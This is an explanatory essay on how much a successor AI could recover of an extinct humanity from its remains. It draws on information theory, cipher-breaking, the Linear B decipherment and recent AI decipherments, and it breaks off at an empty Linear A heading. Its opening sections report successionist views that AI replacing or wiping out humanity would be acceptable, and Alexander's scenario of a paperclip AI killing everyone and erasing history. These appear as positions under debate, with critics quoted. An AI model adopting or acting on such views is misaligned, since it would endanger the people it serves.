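# What successor minds could recover about an extinct civilization from its remains

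## The claim that AI would preserve or restore humanity, and how past recoveries can test it

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence have for decades imagined a world in which humanity is gone and machines carry on. A successor mind is an artificial mind that holds power after humanity has lost its place or died out. In these scenarios it is far more capable than any person ever was, and it has humanity's remains, meaning every physical or digital trace that a civilization leaves, including buildings, landfill, books, graves, hard drives and perhaps the AI models that people trained. How much of human civilization it could recover is partly an empirical question, because people have long tried to recover lost scripts, texts, materials, manufacturing processes and languages from remains, with results ranging from near-complete success to almost nothing.

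Some people who expect or hope that AI will displace humanity take comfort in believing that the AI would preserve what was valuable about us or bring it back later. If they are right, extinction would be a smaller loss than it looks.

### Four separate claims

The comforting thought bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. The successor will carry human culture in itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected this in his book *Mind Children* (1988), where culture passes directly from one generation of machines to the next with no further need of human biology.
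2. The successor will keep humanity's records. The essayist Scott Alexander comes close to this in the hopeful half of *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a story in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their human forebears fondly.
3. The successor will reconstruct people and their world from traces. *Mind Children* also contains the boldest version of this idea, a proposal to reconstruct the dead.
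4. The successor will want to. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because humanity is more interesting than rocks.

How much human culture machines could preserve depends on where it is stored. Moravec wrote that culture is held outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Machines could inherit the libraries and computers, but whatever is stored only in people's nervous systems is lost when those people die. Moravec regretted how much of a person's hard-won mental life disappears this way.

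Keeping records takes storage and a reason to continue devoting resources to it. Alexander pairs his hopeful story with a grim one, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, then erases all records of human history to turn their atoms into paperclips. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between the two. He also notes that almost any goal would lead a machine to take an interest in some subjects, but might not lead it to art or music. Even the paperclip machine would study physics to build better paperclip factories.

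Of the four claims, the reconstruction claim depends least on how the successor behaves at the start, because reconstruction could begin after a long period in which the successor ignored its predecessors. It also requires the most information to survive in the traces.

Musk was already making his argument about motive in July 2023, when he said that a "maximally curious" AI would be pro-humanity (Fortune, 2023). In the 2026 interview he added that eliminating humanity would free up material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and would lose the information associated with humanity. Patel objected that humans may be more interesting than rocks but still less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Patel also argued that truth-seeking in science need not bring care for people, since Soviet and Nazi physicists successfully sought the truth about physics and that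 gave nobody a reason to want them in power. Musk conceded that he was talking about probabilities.

Musk expects a curious AI to spare people because their disappearance would destroy information. But an AI that could rebuild humanity from its traces whenever it liked would lose much less by letting humanity die, a further difficulty not discussed in the interview. Stronger evidence that reconstruction is possible would therefore weaken this particular reason for keeping people alive.

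### Successionism and its critics

The view that AI should take humanity's place is called successionism. The journalist Sigal Samuel described its supporters in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The symposium was about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the event, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it, and asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it can take it further.

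Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that because AIs have learned from human text, the human spirit will in some sense live on.

Archaeological evidence can test the researcher's position but not Faggella's. The researcher is making a claim about preservation, so how much of a people survives in its texts should matter to him. Faggella's argument doesn't depend on preservation. Someone who cares only about how much conscious experience the universe contains, and how good it is, can accept the loss of every human language and song if something better follows.

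Other well-known figures in technology have expressed views similar to Faggella's. Google's cofounder Larry Page argued in 2015 that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wrote that it has no particular allegiance to biology. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compared AIs to children in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, saying that no parent would want a button to turn a child off. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

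Musk's position has become harder to classify. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Émile Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to be endorsing the replacement of humanity.

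It is unclear how many people hold the view. Samuel calls it highly influential and no longer fringe. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay about her first weeks among AI researchers in San Francisco, writes that it does not seem popular or common, although she has overheard people say that humanity could acceptably disappear if something better took its place. Both base their impressions on conversations. The symposium's guest list shows that successionists work at important companies, but not what share of the staff they make up. Faggella himself told a dissenting speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

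Teslo distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", in which humans survive but entrust the direction of their future to an AI. Handoverism may have much wider support than successionism. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. After a handover, people would still be alive to remember the past, so the problem of recovery would not arise in the same form.

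In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, a critic of the idea, argues that it spreads because AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is no catastrophe relieves the pain. He adds that ideas that dwell on the worst of the human condition help because they make the loss seem less tragic. An appealing idea can still be true, but this appeal is a good reason to check the consoling parts carefully, and the promise of preservation is among the most consoling.

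Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a larger group who reject replacement by separate machines but still want posthumans to take over, as long as those posthumans are present people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way. The difference matters for recovery because transformed people keep their memories, at least at first, while a machine built from scratch has only the remains to work from.

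### Recovery, restoration and five levels

Recovery means gaining true knowledge of something lost. Restoration means bringing it back into existence or use, which requires more than knowledge. For example, a historian can know a great deal about a dead language without being able to converse in it or having anyone to converse with.

A finer scale helps in comparing cases. Take a grandmother's recipe for rye bread, some years after her death.

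1. A trace survives. Her recipe card is still in a kitchen drawer.
2. Someone can read it. A grandson makes out the handwriting and knows the language.
3. Someone understands it. The card calls for "a moderate oven" and "the usual flour", and he works out what temperature and what flour she had in mind.
4. Someone can reproduce the thing. He bakes a loaf that she would have accepted as her own.
5. The thing is again part of someone's life. The family eats the bread on Saturdays, complains about the crust and teaches the children to make it.

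Reading and understanding the card are recovery. Baking the loaf is restoration, and having it on the table every week is a fuller restoration. The levels usually come in this order, but they don't have to. A neighbour who spent years baking beside the grandmother can make the bread without having seen the card. The grandson may understand every word and still be unable to make it, because the mill has closed or the sourdough starter, a living culture of yeast and bacteria, died in the fridge.

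The fifth level is hard to make sense of once humanity is gone. The family was still there to receive its bread. A successor that baked a perfect loaf would have nobody to give it to unless it had also restored people, or unless its own existence counted as a life that bread could be part of.

### Carriers, tacit knowledge and checks

The neighbour is a living carrier, meaning a person or community that still speaks the language or practises the skill. She is useful because she has tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. She knows by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. If asked to explain, she might say "until it's ready", which doesn't help anyone who has not felt it. But she can stand next to the grandson and tell him that this batch is too wet, which a card cannot do.

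The neighbour can also judge the result. The grandson needs an independent check, meaning evidence he didn't use to make the reconstruction. Comparing his loaf with the card proves little, because he followed the card. It counts for something if the neighbour tastes the loaf and recognises it. An old letter found afterwards, in which the grandmother grumbles about how long the loaves take to rise, would also count.

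Checks matter most where part of the record is missing. Suppose a stain covers the quantity of salt. An ultraviolet lamp might reveal the ink underneath, and the grandson would then be reading a surviving trace. Or he might look through a hundred other rye recipes, see that salt is usually about two percent of the weight of the flour, and write in that amount. This is gap-filling, the prediction of a missing part from the pattern of surviving examples. It works when the grandmother did what most bakers do, but not where she had her own way of doing things, which may be why the family misses her bread. Greater skill at prediction makes the guess more plausible, but without a check it doesn't make the guess easier to tell from a fact.

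A successor mind would have no neighbour of the extinct civilization to ask. It could still check its work by setting aside part of the remains, reconstructing that part from the rest, and comparing the two. This only works where enough has survived to set some aside.

### How far the comparison reaches

In every past recovery, humans were studying other humans, which helped them, perhaps more than they noticed. Someone facing an unread clay tablet can guess that it lists sheep or grain because she knows that people eat, keep accounts and worry about being cheated. A mind with no body and no such worries might not think of that guess. This handicap would be less serious for a successor descended from models trained on human writing, because it would have read about human needs such as hunger.

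In other respects the successor would be much better off. It might have skills that no scholar or engineer has had, far more time, and far more data than any ancient city left behind. In many failed recoveries, a few specialists worked with little money, so those failures are weak evidence about what a far more capable mind could do.

The record of past cases also makes recovery look more common than it is, because it contains only losses that somebody knows about. It doesn't count a language that vanished without leaving a name or an inscription as a failed decipherment, or a craft that nobody cared to revive as a failed revival.

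So the count of past successes and failures cannot simply carry over to a successor, but the reasons for the failures can. A successor might succeed where people lacked the skill, but its skill would not obviously help where the information no longer existed anywhere.

Skill and data are separate conditions, and motive and value are two more. A mind with the card, the flour and a perfect command of baking may have no interest in bread. A successor could also recover everything without bringing back what made it worth having. Samuel raises this objection to the successionists in Vox, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans. If she is right, a complete and accurate archive of humanity would preserve much information but perhaps no value in a universe with nobody left to care about it. Faggella would answer that the successor also counts as someone.

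## Why greater intelligence cannot recover information that is gone

A successor mind could be far better than any scholar at interpreting remains, but it would still have only the remains to interpret. In information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, the exact form of this limit is the data processing inequality. If X influences Z only through Y, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does.

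Suppose an ancient council once took a vote, and a successor studies everything the vote affected that still exists. However long it studies this evidence, its conclusions cannot contain more information about how the council voted than the evidence does, and they can contain less if the successor misreads it.

"Information" here means mutual information, the amount that an observer learns on average about one thing by observing another:

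$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The term p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y the value y. If X and Y are independent, the sum is zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss holds one bit. The inequality is then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), and its proof is short. The information that Y and Z together hold about X splits up in two ways:

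$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

The second term on the left is the information about X that Z adds for someone who already knows Y. It is zero, because X reaches Z only through Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

The proof holds however Z is produced from Y, whether by a lucky guess or by a calculation that runs for a million years. But Y has to include every source the successor can draw on. An archaeologist who seems to get more out of a tablet than it contains is using what she knows from other tablets, so those count as part of Y too.

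### A fact copied a hundred times

Suppose a line of scribes hands down the result of a yes-or-no vote, each copying from the one before with a 1 percent chance of writing the opposite. A second error can undo a first, so we track the correlation with the original, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the copy is no better than a guess. Each copying multiplies the correlation by 1 − 2 × 0.01, or 0.98. After 100 copyings it has fallen to 0.98^100, about 0.13, and the last copy is right with probability (1 + 0.13)/2, about 57 percent. That copy retains about a hundredth of the original's one bit of information.

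If 100 separate lines of scribes start from the original and the last copy in each line survives, a majority vote among those 100 copies is right about 91 percent of the time.

| Copyings in each line | Correlation with the original | One surviving copy is right | Majority of 100 independent lines is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | almost always |
| 50 | 0.36 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 91% |
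| 200 | 0.02 | 51% | 57% |

A more intelligent reader would not change these figures. If the copies are equally reliable and there is no other evidence, no method beats choosing the reading found in most of them. More copies help only if they are independent. If all 100 lines of copies went back to one manuscript made at the fiftieth copying, the best possible reader would be right only 68 percent of the time, because even a near-perfect reconstruction of that manuscript would include its errors.

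Real copying usually falls between these extremes, with copies branching from copies. *Survey*, Mossel's review of the mathematics of such branching, considers the case where every copy gives rise to b more, each with error rate ε. The latest generation keeps some information about the original forever if b(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, and otherwise loses it all in the long run. A single line of copies always fails this test, but if every copy leads to two more, some information survives at error rates below about 14.6 percent. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) recounts an earlier proof that, above the same threshold, the original remains partly recoverable even if the final copies are also slightly damaged or misread.

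### How many traces does the past leave?

Philosophers of science disagree about how often the real past resembles the hundred lines and how often it resembles the single one. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that past events usually leave abundant traces. When a baseball breaks a window, glass flies everywhere, and a few of the pieces are enough to show what happened. A criminal who wants to leave no evidence has to remove each footprint and each flake of skin separately. David Lewis called this pattern the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event typically leaves many effects, and many different small sets of them would each be enough to infer it.

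Cleland's main example is the death of the dinosaurs. Geologists found about ten parts per billion of iridium in a thin layer of rock, compared with a usual level of about 0.3. Iridium is more common in asteroids than in the Earth's crust. Then they found shocked quartz, which forms in asteroid impacts and nuclear explosions. The layer also contains soot and tiny drops of glass. Cleland argues that the case for an impact would be excellent even without the iridium.

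This is good evidence that large events leave redundant traces, but the question about the dinosaurs was coarse. A few shards show that a window broke but are much less help in working out what the child who threw the ball was shouting. Much of what people value in a culture is this finer kind of detail. Cleland herself accepts that traces fade and may disappear altogether.

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, work out when that happens. They consider a system that moves among a fixed set of states, with probabilities that never change and depend only on its present state. If the system can get from any state to any other and isn't locked into a regular cycle, the information its present state holds about its past shrinks exponentially towards zero. The line of scribes is such a system.

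Systems that can get stuck in one state, however, can keep some information about their past indefinitely. In an animal population with two versions of a trait, no mutation, and only chance deciding which animals breed, one version eventually takes over and stays. If every animal has version A after an unlimited time, that still favours the hypothesis that all the animals had it at some earlier time over the hypothesis that 5 percent did, by 20 to 1.

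Sober and Steel also show that a trait is weaker evidence about the past if natural selection favoured it, because it would probably have spread from almost any starting point. They connect this to Darwin's remark that useful features are poor evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish, for example, both have fins because both swim. Something similar probably holds for civilizations. A successor would learn little about a people's origins from their rainproof roofs, and more from the order of the letters in their alphabet.

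Both authors stress that the theorem applies only where its conditions hold, and that whether they hold is an empirical question. They also point out that branching counteracts the loss of information, so an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants can be easier to know about than a recent one with two.

The philosopher Derek Turner is more pessimistic than Cleland. In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005), he replied that her conclusion doesn't follow from Lewis's asymmetry, because investigators can be unable to tell which of two accounts of an event is true even when the event left plenty of effects. He gave the colour of the dinosaurs as one example of something we would probably never know.

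Turner was wrong about his example, the colours of dinosaurs. In Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, the palaeontologist Jakob Vinther describes seeing millions of tiny sausage shapes in fossil feathers under an electron microscope. Researchers including his supervisor had been finding these shapes for decades and had identified them as bacteria. Vinther thought they were melanosomes, the small bodies that hold pigment, whose shape is related to colour in living birds. Palaeontologists have since used them to infer the colours of several feathered dinosaurs, though The Scientist describes a 15-year debate about the results. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) admits that he lost his bet but argues that the episode matters less to the general dispute than it might seem.

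Turner has a point, since one surprise doesn't show how many other questions will turn out the same way. But the episode does show how hard it is to tell a lost trace from an unrecognised one. The information about colour had been in museum drawers all along. A successor would probably find many unrecognised traces like this, but nobody can say in advance how many.

Adrian Currie, another philosopher of science, is more hopeful, for a different reason. He argues that researchers can learn about an event from more than its own traces, because past events depend on one another. Someone who knows that a city had a hundred thousand inhabitants can infer that grain came in from the countryside, even if no granary survives. Such inferences explain how historians can learn a lot from little evidence. The inequality still applies, because the evidence for the city's size is also part of Y. This reasoning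 works best for what usually happens, so it would be little help in working out what the grain merchants sang.

### Burnt letters and departing light

Physics gives a reason to doubt that information is ever lost. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could calculate the past as easily as the future. Sober and Steel point out that calculating the past requires laws that are both deterministic and one-to-one, so that two different pasts never lead to the same present. Most physicists think the basic laws meet this condition. If a burned letter had said something else, the exact motions of the ash, smoke, air and light after the fire would be different. In that sense physical processes never destroy information, and a sufficiently capable mind might hope to reconstruct the letter from those motions.

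A rough calculation shows how much information a mind would have to collect to recover a burned letter. A sheet of paper weighs about 5 grams and gives off about 80 kilojoules when it burns. As that heat spreads into surroundings at room temperature, it raises their entropy by about 270 joules per kelvin. *Entropy, biological evolution and the psychological arrow of time* (2014) explains that entropy measures how much information it takes to describe the exact state of a system. This increase comes to about 3 × 10^25 bits, while the letter itself held perhaps 25,000. The letter's bits survive only in how the motions of an enormous number of particles relate to one another, and a mind that measured only some of those particles would find only warm air.

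Some of the light also escapes into space at the speed of light, so no probe sent later can overtake it. Dust or a distant planet could reflect a little of it back. Astronomers have seen reflected light from supernovae centuries after the explosions, but supernovae are extraordinarily bright. A person in full sunshine reflects roughly 10^20 to 10^21 photons of visible light every second. A hundred light years away, that light is spread so thinly that a mirror of one square kilometre would catch one of those photons every few centuries, mixed in with vastly more from the Sun and the Earth.

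So the inequality still applies even if the physics is right. The state of the whole universe may contain the letter, but Y is only the part of that state that a successor can collect.

### What intelligence does add

Human investigators usually fall well short of the maximum set by the inequality, and greater intelligence could close that gap. Mossel's survey compares two methods of reconstructing an ancestor. The first, which biologists often use, chooses the family history that needs the fewest changes. When every copy leads to two more, this method stops working in the long run at an error rate of 12.5 percent, while a simple majority vote keeps working up to 14.6 percent. Between those rates the information is still there, but an investigator needs the right method to recover it. Mossel also describes copying processes in which counting the surviving copies reveals nothing about the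 original, although their arrangement still holds information about it.

Better instruments add more information by making existing traces readable, as the electron microscope did for the feathers. Knowledge of how the world works also helps. For example, a chemist can work out a cooking temperature from a potsherd that a visitor would throw away.

Some knowledge can be regained without any remains. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) distinguishes knowledge of a distant event, which mutual information measures, from abstract knowledge gained through difficult computation. Mutual information with the past doesn't limit the second kind. If every human book disappeared, a successor could still prove that there are infinitely many primes, measure the boiling point of water, and discover that adding a little tin to copper makes a harder metal. These lawlike facts hold wherever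 the same conditions recur, so anyone with the ability and the materials can rediscover them. A one-off fact, such as the name a mother gave her child, can be recovered only from the traces it left. Cleland similarly distinguishes regularities that scientists can test by experiment from particular events in the past.

Many losses are only partly recoverable. A successor could rediscover how yeast makes rye bread rise, but not how much salt one grandmother used. General facts about people, such as the rules by which languages change, are also hard to recover, because a successor with no human speakers to observe would need many recorded examples. Similarly, astronomers cannot experiment on the stars called Cepheids, whose brightness rises and falls, but they have observed enough of them to find the law that links the length of the cycle to the star's true brightness.

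Regularities also narrow down one-off facts by ruling out most of what might have happened. The traces must determine the rest, and how much that is varies enormously. Given enough text, an unread script leaves only the values of a few dozen signs to work out, while rebuilding one dead person means identifying one mind among a vast number of possible ones.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model recovered a one-off fact that people had failed to find for years. It concerned ECDSA, a common standard for digital signatures. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published mathematical curves for it, each derived from an arbitrary-looking number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to hide a weakness.

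Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the best lead, a recollection from inside the NSA. Jerry Solinas, a longtime employee, had supposedly put a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled number of fixed length. Solinas died in 2023, and the colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details.

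According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the sentence theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the NSA's program generated the seeds from the time on the computer's clock, not from a sentence. The program used the time, in whole seconds, to start an ordinary random number generator. It then took the output 20 bytes at a time and tried each piece as a seed until one gave a valid curve. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the clock time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

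Anyone can check this. A 20-byte seed has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, so even 10,000 attempts from each second give only about 6 × 10^11 candidates. A computer can search that many, and they are such a small fraction of all possible seeds that an accidental match can be ruled out. Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. Starting from other clock times, it also produces the seeds of the other curves in the same family.

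In the terms of the inequality, very little information was missing, because picking out one second in two years takes about 26 bits and each seed has 160. Someone still had to think of a clock and a random number generator, and people were looking for sentences instead because of the recollection. But testing a guess took little effort, since checking it against the seeds would show at once whether it was right. If the NSA had rolled dice, the seeds would look just as arbitrary, and no amount of intelligence could show where they came from.

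The discovery also counts against the old suspicion. Valsorda calculates that if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years, and then any of the first 16 valid seeds that followed from it, it would have had barely 30 bits of choice, while the attack critics had described used 70.

The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA's program seems to have accepted, and nobody knows why the program passed over the others. Valsorda and others tried several explanations, but none fit well. A bug that gave the wrong answer half the time remains possible. Someone may still find a rule that selects exactly the published seeds, but if the reason left no pattern in them, it can't be recovered from the seeds alone.

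## Linear B, Linear A and the Indus script: one success and two open cases

An unread script poses much the same problem as the elliptic-curve seeds. Someone has to guess a rule, in this case what each sign stands for, and test it against the surviving text. The script is deciphered when independent texts confirm the guess. This is easiest with a parallel text, which gives the same content in a known and an unknown script. The Rosetta Stone, for example, carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian versions. Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, is the best-known script deciphered without a parallel text.

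The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up Linear B tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Nobody could read the script or knew which language it recorded, but scholars could tell from the start that its signs probably stood for syllables such as *ka* or *to*. There were about 87 signs besides the pictures and numerals, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word. Small pictures of wheels, jars and animals, followed by numerals, also showed that most of the tablets were lists.

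### Word endings, a grid and some Cretan towns

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to guess which language Linear B recorded. In the 1940s she looked for words that began alike and ended differently, and found sets of three that followed the same pattern.

Latin shows why such sets are useful. In a script of syllables that leaves out consonants at the end of syllables, *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* would be do-mi-nu, do-mi-ni and do-mi-no. Someone who knew none of the sounds could still see that only the third sign changes, and infer that the three signs in that position share a consonant. If *servus*, *servi* and *servo* change in the same way, giving se-vu, se-vi and se-vo, then *nu* and *vu* probably share a vowel, and so do *ni* and *vi*. By 1948 Kober, who died in 1950, had worked out relations like these for ten signs without giving a sound to any of them.

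Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended her table into a much larger grid. He put signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and those that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. His evidence came from word endings, apparent spelling variants, and newly published tablets from Pylos on the Greek mainland. For years he expected the language to be related to Etruscan, which was spoken in Italy before Latin replaced it.

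In 1952 Ventris noticed that some of Kober's sets appeared at Knossos but never at Pylos, and guessed that they were the names of Cretan towns. One name had four signs. He already took the first for *a*, because it was common at the start of words and rare inside them, as a sign for a bare vowel would be. The third sign shared a row with one he took for *na* and a column with one he took for *ti*, based on similar signs in a later, readable script from Cyprus. So the third sign had to be *ni*.

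A word of the form a-?-ni-? suggested Amnisos, the harbour town of Knossos, spelled a-mi-ni-so. This reading gave values for *mi* and *so*, and each new value helped to fix the other signs in its row and column. Other names could then be read as Knossos (ko-no-so), Tylissos and Phaistos. The readings also explained Kober's sets. The forms a-mi-ni-si-jo and a-mi-ni-si-ja, which appeared alongside a-mi-ni-so, meant the men and the women of Amnisos. Kober had taken such forms for grammatical cases, but she was right that *so* and *si* share a consonant.

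When Ventris applied the values to other words, Greek words began to appear. For example, the words that introduced totals were to-so and to-sa, which match the Greek for "so much". He announced the result on BBC radio on 1 July 1952. Judson recounts in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that Ventris told listeners he had reached this conclusion only in the previous few weeks, and read out familiar Greek words for shepherd, potter and goldsmith.

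### The tripod tablet

The spelling Ventris proposed was very loose, which left room for doubt. It dropped many consonants and used the same signs for *l* and *r*. The signs pa-te could stand for *patēr* ("father") or *pantes* ("all"). Some scholars suspected that with rules like these he could have found Greek in almost anything.

The best answer came from a tablet that Ventris had not seen. Carl Blegen, who was excavating Pylos, had found it in 1952. He cleaned it the following spring and tried Ventris's sound values on it. Beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron and the number two, the signs spelled ti-ri-po-de, the Greek for tripods. Further along, the word beside a drawing of a four-handled cup began with qe-to-ro, an early Greek form of "four". The word beside a three-handled cup began with ti-ri, "three", and the word beside a cup with no handles was a-no-we, "without ears". Blegen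 wrote to Ventris to ask whether coincidence could be excluded.

If someone assigned about 60 syllables to the signs at random, four particular signs would spell ti-ri-po-de about once in 13 million tries. Several other words might have suited the picture, which makes a chance match more likely, but the words for the cups also had to fit their pictures. The tablet was an independent check, and it could easily have contradicted him.

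Ventris also did not set out to find Greek. Kober had worked out how signs were related without assuming any language, and Ventris built most of his grid while expecting something like Etruscan. Any influence that expectation had on the grid would not have favoured Greek.

### What the tablets contained

People could now read the administrative records of palaces that had burned down more than three thousand years earlier. Judson quotes Ventris as calling them "prosaic and often trivial". They list workers with their trades, a goatherd and the owner of his animals, and chariot wheels sorted into elm, willow and metal. Historians have learned a great deal from them about who worked for the palaces and what the palaces owned. But the surviving tablets include no poems, letters or histories, so they don't record any stories the people of Knossos may have told about their past.

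Some Linear B signs still can't be read with certainty. Judson reports that Ventris had values for only about two-thirds of the signs at the time of his broadcast, and that nearly one-sixth are still uncertain or unknown almost seventy years later. Many of these are too rare to decipher with confidence. If a sign appears in only three damaged words, a decipherer has little to test a guess against, however well she reads the rest.

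Computers have since repeated part of Ventris's work. Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* describes a program by Jiaming Luo and colleagues that took two to three hours to match 67.3 percent of the Linear B words in its test to their Greek equivalents. That is impressive, but the program had Greek to compare them with, and people had taken half a century to find out that the language was Greek.

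### How much text is enough?

In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how much text it takes to break a cipher. Suppose an unread text is in a known language, and each sign stands for one unit of that language. A key is a complete list of what the signs stand for. If the text is very short, many wrong keys will produce something that makes sense. A three-letter English cipher could be "cat", "dog" or hundreds of other words. As the text gets longer, more of the wrong keys produce nonsense, until only the right one is left. The length at which this happens is called the unicity distance.

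The calculation needs two quantities. One is the number of possible keys, expressed in bits as H(K). The other is the redundancy of the language, D, which measures how far its rules and habits limit what can come next. In English, for instance, a *q* nearly always has a *u* after it. A wrong key turns the text into more or less random signs, and a random string of n signs makes sense with a probability of about 2 to the power −nD. Multiplying by the number of keys gives the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sense:

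$$\text{wrong solutions}\approx 2^{H(K)-nD}$$

This falls to one when n reaches the unicity distance U:

$$U=\frac{H(K)}{D}$$

If 87 signs can stand for 87 syllables in any order, there are 87! possible keys, or about 440 bits. If the redundancy is 2 bits per sign, the unicity distance (the length of text needed to single out one key) is about 220 signs. A text of 100 signs would still leave around 2^240 wrong solutions, while with 250 signs the chance that even one survives is about one in 2^60. For a script with 400 distinct signs, the key would be about 2,890 bits and the unicity distance about 1,440 signs.

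With a complete grid of fifteen consonants and five vowels, a decipherer only has to decide which consonant belongs to each row and which vowel to each column. By the same arithmetic, that takes about 47 bits, compared with 440 for the bare list of signs. Ventris's grid was incomplete and contained mistakes, so he had more left to work out, but the reduction explains how a handful of town names could lead him to decipher the whole script.

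Linear A, an older script from Crete, has about as many syllable signs as Linear B, and about 7,500 characters of it survive. The Indus script, from what is now Pakistan and north-west India, has about 400 distinct signs by the older counts, and a recent collection contains about 11,000 signs of text. These totals are about 34 and 8 times the lengths that the formula gives, yet neither script has a generally accepted reading.

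### A letter from Napoleon's army

The formula works well where its conditions hold. In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent Marshal Marmont a letter in cipher that stayed unread for 217 years. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, the AI engineer Carter Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and a single prompt in September 2026, and the model solved it within six hours.

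Church didn't believe the result at first, since models sometimes produce outrageous claims. He was persuaded because anyone can apply the key and read the result, and a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing a coherent message that also fits the history. This is Shannon's argument. Napoleon's officers wrote in French, a language with millions of speakers and an enormous literature. The sender and recipient had agreed on fixed values, or Marmont could not have read his orders. Historians also know where Marmont was in 1809, so they can check the decipherment against evidence outside the letter.

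People are solving other old ciphers in the same way. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that AI is letting non-specialists read historical documents that only scholars and dedicated hobbyists could tackle before. A successor mind would probably be very good at solving any cipher in a language it knew, as long as the message was long enough.

### What changes when the language is unknown

If the language of Linear A were one of the well-recorded languages, not knowing which one would hardly hinder a fast enough computer. People speak about 7,000 languages today, and picking one of them takes about 13 bits of information. At 2 bits of redundancy per sign, seven more signs of text would supply that.

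Redundancy helps a decipherer only if she can recognise it. If she knows the language, she can tell a sentence from gibberish, but if it left no other trace and has no known relatives, she can notice that some signs go together without being able to tell whether a proposed word is real. She may then be able to use only a small fraction of a bit of redundancy.

Loose sign values have a similar effect. If a decipherer can choose between two readings each time a sign occurs, for example by adding or omitting a vowel, she gains one bit of freedom per sign, which must be subtracted from the redundancy per sign. If she allows four readings and the redundancy is 2 bits per sign, none remains, and no amount of text can rule out the wrong decipherments.

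| Usable redundancy, in bits per sign | Text needed for 87 signs | Text needed for 400 signs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 1,440 |
| 1 | 440 | 2,890 |
| 0.25 | 1,760 | 11,500 |
| 0.05 | 8,800 | 57,700 |

The Indus texts fall short in the last two rows of the table, as do Linear A's 7,500 characters in the last row. The real values for both scripts are unknown, so we can't tell which row applies to either. The comfortable margins in the first row therefore depend on an assumption that nobody can check.

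If the language is unknown, a decipherer must also work out what its words mean. If the decipherer proposes meanings for 400 words and picks each from a thousand possibilities, those choices come to about 4,000 bits, nine times as many as the sounds of all 87 signs.

### Linear A: sounds without a language

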